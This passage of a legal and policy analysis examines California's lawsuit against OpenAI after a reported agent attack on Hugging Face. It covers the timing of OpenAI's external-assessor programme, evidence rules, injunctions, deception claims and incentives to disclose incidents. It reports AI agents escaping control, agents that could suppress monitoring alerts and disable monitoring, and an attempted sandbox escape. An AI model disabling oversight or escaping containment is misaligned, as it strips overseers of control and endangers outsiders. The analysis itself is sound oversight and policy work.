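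The lawsuit could have affected the day OpenAI announced the programme. If OpenAI had planned to announce it on some working day within a four-week period, it had a one in 20 chance of picking the day of the suit by accident. That is unlikely enough to raise suspicion, but OpenAI might well have timed the announcement to match an appearance by Altman, its chief executive. He spoke at a Semafor conference that Monday, where, NPR reports, he said outside opinions on safety work would become "increasingly important and valuable". Bonta's office might also have known about the announcement and chosen the date of the suit accordingly, though nothing public suggests this.

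Pachocki had asked for shared safety bars in September, ten weeks before the suit. His November essay added the measure, and publishing it did not help OpenAI in court. California Attorney General Bonta alleges that the models OpenAI is developing are "drastically more advanced" than those on the market. OpenAI's published scores include an unreleased model at 0.732, well below the 0.761 of its newest released model. Bonta can use that figure to support his allegation, so a lawyer preparing OpenAI's defence is unlikely to have suggested releasing it.

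The proposal fits OpenAI's defence in one respect, because limits on every leading lab would frame dangerous models as an industry-wide problem, and OpenAI's spokesperson had complained that the state was singling the company out. But Pachocki had already described the problem as a shared one in September, so the lawsuit may not be why he said so again.

California's lawsuit is least likely to explain Wang's essay, which responded to a proof announced only two days earlier. Four nonprofits had sued Meta ten days before the essay, but Wang's statement that people will struggle to control superintelligence gives them another quotation to use against the company. If legal caution had guided Wang, he would probably have written something blander or nothing at all.

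### Investigations that began before the suit

A lawsuit is often the last stage of a dispute that both sides have known about for months. OpenAI had plenty of warning that governments were interested in the July attack:

- In August, a coalition of states wrote to OpenAI demanding transparency. On 24 August, Alabama announced a subpoena about the hack, according to the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026).
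- By 6 September, Bonta had opened a formal investigation. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing POLITICO, quotes him saying that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start".
- In late September, a public interest law nonprofit sued OpenAI in a California state court. It argued that the company had known its agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.
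- On 1 October, Bonta announced that he had served an investigative subpoena the day before, in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026).

The complaint refers to subpoenas in the plural, but the date of only one appears to be public. That subpoena came 47 days before the lawsuit. At almost the same time, news surfaced that the Federal Trade Commission would likely escalate its probe into OpenAI and other developers, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

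Bonta also had influence over OpenAI through an earlier deal. In 2025 he cleared the company's restructuring after it signed a binding agreement with safety and security commitments. According to Shopifreaks, these included an internal committee to review each model. This is apparently the Safety and Security Committee that will now receive Transluce's unredacted findings, so part of the new programme relies on an arrangement OpenAI had already made with the state.

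So official pressure could have contributed even to Altman's pledge on 12 September, which came after Alabama's subpoena and the start of Bonta's investigation. But Altman was matching a promise Anthropic had made the same day, and Bonta was investigating OpenAI, not Anthropic. The simplest explanation is that the July attack led to both the investigations and the pledges. It frightened people in the industry and gave attorneys general something to investigate. The pledges and investigations would then come within weeks of each other even if neither had caused the other.

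The legal pressure may explain the programme's limits better than its existence. Altman promised "employee level" access before Bonta served the known subpoena, and the agreements OpenAI signed after it gave outsiders much less. A company that expects a lawsuit has a good reason to keep outsiders away from Slack and to control what they publish from conversations with staff. NPR reports that Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI fired in October, offered a simpler explanation on X, that Altman's tweet was "just an awkward overpromise" OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly. Concern about trade secrets could also explain the limits. Drafts of the agreements could help settle this by showing whether the terms became stricter after 30 September.

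### Other lawsuits and laws

The nonprofits sued more companies than Bonta did and asked for a more drastic remedy. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), dated 12 November, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. The other plaintiffs are Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. The plaintiffs argue that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems and "must be stopped". Their lawyers include Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, Jason Harrow of Gerstein Harrow, and Tyler Whitmer of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology.

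This suit came only one day before the notice, so it can't explain Transluce's agreement either. The nonprofits may also find it harder than Bonta to establish their right to sue. Section 17204 of the Business and Professions Code lets private plaintiffs sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they have suffered an injury and lost money or property, a requirement that doesn't apply to Bonta. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this test by diverting staff time to counter a practice that threatens its mission. The nonprofits will probably need to make a similar argument.

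*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight more attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October. The states coordinated their suits, which share large identical passages and the same outside counsel. But the suits mostly concern harm to ChatGPT users, so inviting METR to examine a reinforcement learning run would do little to answer them.

The White House accord is a better explanation for the assessors because OpenAI cites it. Duball gives its formal name as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump suggested a committee of about 10 people to "watch over the whole enterprise". That suggestion might have given OpenAI a reason to have something to show by November. But the accord does not explain why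 OpenAI chose embedded assessors, since an ordinary auditor would have satisfied it.

Questions from European regulators may also help explain the November moves. By mid-October, the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month, too late to have influenced what they did in November. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. For a company with $50 billion in annual turnover, the maximum would be $1.5 billion. OpenAI may be able to avoid a fine, because some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers models that are still being tested.

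State laws give labs a reason to prepare for outside scrutiny. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. A lab that has already worked with assessors will find those audits easier and may influence what counts as a good one. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California's SB 53 already requires reports within 15 days. Both laws make it harder for a lab to keep quiet about serious incidents, though neither requires labs to give outsiders anything like employee-level access.

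In Congress, some proposals, none of which is law, resemble compulsory versions of what OpenAI and Pachocki suggested. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer on 4 December, describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. OpenAI has a reason to show that voluntary assessors work before Congress imposes its own. But lawmakers could also be borrowing ideas from the labs.

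### The cryptography statement

A stronger case of government influence came in December. Early that month, the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency, which handles US codebreaking and communications security, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's summary, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*. On 5 December the companies said in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards against their models helping people develop new attacks.

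The link is much closer here than with the lawsuit. Officials reportedly made a specific request, and two rivals then issued a joint statement on the same subject. No one has reported that Bonta asked OpenAI to hire Apollo or Meta's AI chief to write an essay.

The companies did not announce the pause that the agency had reportedly asked for. They started the process themselves by telling the government about the weaknesses, and they may have restricted access before the agency asked. The government may have influenced the timing and the public statement more than the precautions.

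### Whether later repairs can prove earlier fault

OpenAI's new measures could affect the case, whatever caused them. California could argue that if OpenAI can monitor all its advanced training runs now, it should have done so in July. Section 1151 of California's Evidence Code limits that argument. If precautions would have made an event less likely, but someone took them only afterward, the other side can't use them to prove negligence or "culpable conduct" in connection with the event. Without this rule, people might put off repairs for fear that a jury would treat them as an admission of fault.

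The rule has limits. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), a manufacturer had switched from aluminium to iron for a gearbox part after an accident. The California Supreme Court allowed evidence of the switch because the plaintiff claimed strict liability, which does not require proof of negligence. The court also doubted that a mass producer would refuse to improve a product just to keep the improvement out of a trial.

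Bonta could try to extend this reasoning to the Unfair Competition Law. In *Cortez v. Purolator Air Filtration Products* (2000), the same court described liability under that law as strict. OpenAI could reply that the state wants to prove the company knowingly ran dangerous experiments without proper oversight, which sounds like culpable conduct. OpenAI's argument seems stronger on the allegations about July, while Bonta's seems stronger on the deception claim, which does not require anyone to have been careless.

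Courts can also admit evidence of later measures for other purposes. Suppose an OpenAI witness testified that monitoring every reinforcement learning run was impossible in July. Bonta could try to contradict the witness with OpenAI's statement, three months later, that it was monitoring every such run for its most capable models. He couldn't use the statement this way if OpenAI didn't dispute that the monitoring had been possible.

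The rule may also protect a repair without protecting the investigation that led to it. A federal court in California drew that distinction under the similar federal rule in *Fasanaro v. Mooney Aircraft* (1988). That decision doesn't bind a state judge, but if the judge followed it, Bonta could use what OpenAI's technical report of 26 August revealed about the missed warning signs, even if he couldn't use the changes OpenAI made afterwards.

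### Whether voluntary change can prevent an injunction

OpenAI might argue that the court has nothing left to order, since the company has fixed its monitoring and invited outsiders in. Section 17203 of the Business and Professions Code lets a court issue an injunction against a business that "has engaged" in unfair competition, so stopping the conduct doesn't by itself rule one out. But an injunction is meant to prevent future harm, and in *People v. Toomey* (1984), the Court of Appeal said a court should deny one if there is no reasonable probability that the past conduct will recur.

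That is a hard standard for OpenAI to meet. In *Marin County Board of Realtors v. Palsson* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a court keeps its power over a case when a defendant stops a practice but can resume it at will. Transluce's and Apollo's pilots are temporary, and OpenAI can decline to renew either. OpenAI also lost control again after July, in the incident that led to its September pause. A judge could easily find a reasonable probability of another escape.

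The nuisance claim is harder still to defeat through new practices alone. In *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products* (2017), the Court of Appeal upheld an order making paint companies pay to deal with lead paint that remained in older California homes decades after they had stopped selling it for that use. OpenAI could distinguish the case by arguing that shutting down an escaped agent removes the hazard. Bonta would answer that the hazard is the way OpenAI runs its experiments, and that it remains as long as those experiments are unsafe.

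OpenAI may have a better argument that a judge shouldn't be running AI safety at all. California courts can decline to issue an injunction that would require them to settle complicated economic or technical policy and then supervise it. The Court of Appeal relied on this principle in *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), a dispute over nursing hours. But the assessors weaken this argument, because a judge who doubted the court's ability to inspect a sandbox could order OpenAI to keep independent evaluators and have them report back. OpenAI has shown that outsiders can work inside the company by starting the pilots.

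The new measures would probably help more with penalties. Section 17206 requires the court to consider how serious, persistent and wilful the misconduct was. OpenAI could point to its pauses and its decision to invite METR back after a critical report. It could also offer to make some of the measures binding in a settlement. That would give Bonta a way to punish OpenAI for dropping them, which a voluntary programme does not. Pachocki's essay is much less useful here because it does not commit OpenAI to any limit.

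### New promises and the deception claim

With every new assurance, a company makes another statement that the state can check. The leading California case on companies' statements about their own conduct is *Kasky v. Nike* (2002). Activists had accused Nike of mistreating workers in its Asian factories, and the company defended itself in press releases and letters to universities. Marc Kasky, a Californian, sued under the Unfair Competition Law, alleging that some of the statements were false. Nike argued that the First Amendment protected them as part of a public debate. The California Supreme Court held, by four votes to three, that the statements could be commercial speech, which gets less protection, because a company was making factual claims about its own business to potential customers. The parties settled in 2003 without a trial on whether Nike had lied.

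A court applying *Kasky* would consider the speaker, the intended audience and whether the statement was about the company's own products or operations. Pachocki's forecast that AI may speed up pretraining in 2027 is mostly opinion, but OpenAI's claim that it trains frontier models without live internet access is a statement of fact about its operations. Wang's essay is largely a warning. Wang's later assurance that Meta has "rigorous processes" to ensure each step is safe is closer to Nike's statements, though Meta might argue that this assurance is too vague to prove false. Bonta has not sued Meta, but the nonprofits have invoked the same statute against it.

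Altman's pledge of "employee level" access is more specific but harder to classify. OpenAI did not give the assessors that access, but a broken promise is not necessarily deceptive. Under section 1572 of the Civil Code, a promise made without any intention of keeping it counts as fraud. The Unfair Competition Law is broader, so Bonta might argue that the pledge misled people whatever Altman intended. Korbak's description of an "awkward overpromise" suggests poor judgement more than a lie. OpenAI also published narrower terms in November, which limits how long the pledge could have misled anyone.

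SB 53 has a more direct rule that bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, compared with $2,500 under the Unfair Competition Law. Bonta did not list SB 53 in the complaint's caption. One possible reason is that the law limits catastrophic risk to extreme harm, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in property damage from one incident.

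These rules could encourage labs to make vaguer promises, because "we can halt a job within 35 seconds" is easy to test and "we take safety seriously" is almost impossible to disprove. If only the specific promise creates a legal risk, lawyers will prefer the vague one, and the public will learn less. A court could reduce the problem by being lenient with labs that correct their statements honestly and promptly.

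### Whether the state could obtain the evaluators' reports

OpenAI's agreements let it request redactions from published reports, but a court can require it to hand over material it would not publish. Section 2017.010 of the Code of Civil Procedure lets a party obtain anything relevant and unprivileged, even if it only leads to other evidence. Bonta could demand the unredacted reports from OpenAI and its Foundation. He could also subpoena Apollo, METR, Transluce or Goodfire for their own records, which might include notes of conversations that Apollo can't publish. A confidentiality agreement between a company and its assessor would not normally block such a demand.

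OpenAI could still object on several grounds. Evidence Code section 1060 protects trade secrets, unless the protection would tend to conceal fraud or otherwise cause injustice. A judge would probably deal with many such objections by letting the state's lawyers see the material under an order not to disclose it, so the public might see no more than before. Communications with OpenAI's lawyers have stronger protection, but OpenAI can't make an existing safety report privileged by sending it to a lawyer.

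Companies have sometimes asked courts to protect their internal criticism, arguing that people will be less honest if opponents can read it. The Court of Appeal rejected such a privilege in *Cloud v. Superior Court* (1996) because California law leaves the creation of new privileges to the legislature. The legislature has protected the records of hospital committees in which doctors review one another's work, under Evidence Code section 1157, but AI assessors have no similar protection.

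Even if Bonta obtained a Transluce report saying that OpenAI's honesty test was badly flawed, he could not automatically use it at trial to prove the flaw, because it would be an outsider's statement made outside court. He might need someone from Transluce to testify. He could more easily use the report to show that the Foundation's committee had been warned, since that would not depend on whether Transluce was right. OpenAI's own statements are easier to use, because Evidence Code section 1220 lifts the hearsay bar when a party's statement is offered against that party.

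The assessors' findings would also be more relevant to the future than to what happened in July. METR is examining OpenAI's largest run to date, and Transluce started work in December. If they find serious failures, Bonta will have recent evidence that the company still needs a court order, but if they find few, OpenAI can use the findings as evidence against one. OpenAI can't know in advance which side might want the reports in court.

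### How disclosure affects liability

Bonta has already used OpenAI's own disclosures against it. Boone reports two examples from the complaint. In early October, OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. The count of more than 80 losses of control also came from OpenAI.

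The October disclosure is direct evidence for Bonta because it concerns OpenAI's own safeguards. The research is less direct because its finding could apply to any lab, though it may show that OpenAI knew supervision was getting harder. Citing the research is fair, since what a company knew affects whether it behaved responsibly, but doing so may also make other labs hesitate to publish similar work.

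The nonprofits rely even more on the companies' own statements. They quote Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly" and Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world". They also cite Anthropic's warning to investors, in its amended filing of 10 November, that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic could hardly have left this out, because securities law requires companies to disclose material risks to investors. The disclosure protects Anthropic from investor lawsuits over undisclosed risks, but it can also be used as evidence in lawsuits over the dangers of AI.

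Saying nothing is also risky for a lab, since Bonta accuses OpenAI of stonewalling too. The company faces criticism both for what it has disclosed and for what it has withheld. But a detailed incident report gives an opponent facts to use at trial, while silence mostly invites suspicion, unless a subpoena or an employee reveals the facts anyway.

OpenAI's main reason not to disclose another incident would be the danger that it would help the state win an injunction changing how OpenAI trains its models, or help other people sue for damages. The penalty for a single incident would not discourage disclosure, since admitting one more would cost the two defendants $5,000 in total if the court counted each incident as one violation.

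Mandatory reporting is one way to reduce this problem. If every lab has to report incidents within 72 hours, an honest lab loses less by reporting, because its rivals must report too. This works only if the definition of a reportable incident covers incidents like these. SB 53's definition includes loss of control of a model when it causes death or bodily injury, and the Hugging Face attack caused neither.

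Lawmakers could also restrict how the state uses voluntary reports, as the US does in aviation. Pilots can report safety problems to NASA, and federal rules generally stop the aviation regulator from using those reports to penalise them, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. An AI version could protect reports of near misses, such as an agent's failed attempt to leave a sandbox, but not reports of attacks that harmed outsiders. Broader protection would have kept much of Bonta's evidence out of court.

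So far, the lawsuit has not made OpenAI stop publishing. It released its perplexity scores six days after Bonta sued, and on 3 December it published an account of the weaknesses in its alignment tests. Bonta kept up the public pressure, writing in his 22 November newsletter that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). But OpenAI's two publications describe models and methods, which are less risky to discuss than specific failures. A better test will be whether OpenAI reports the next escape as fully as it reported the one in July.
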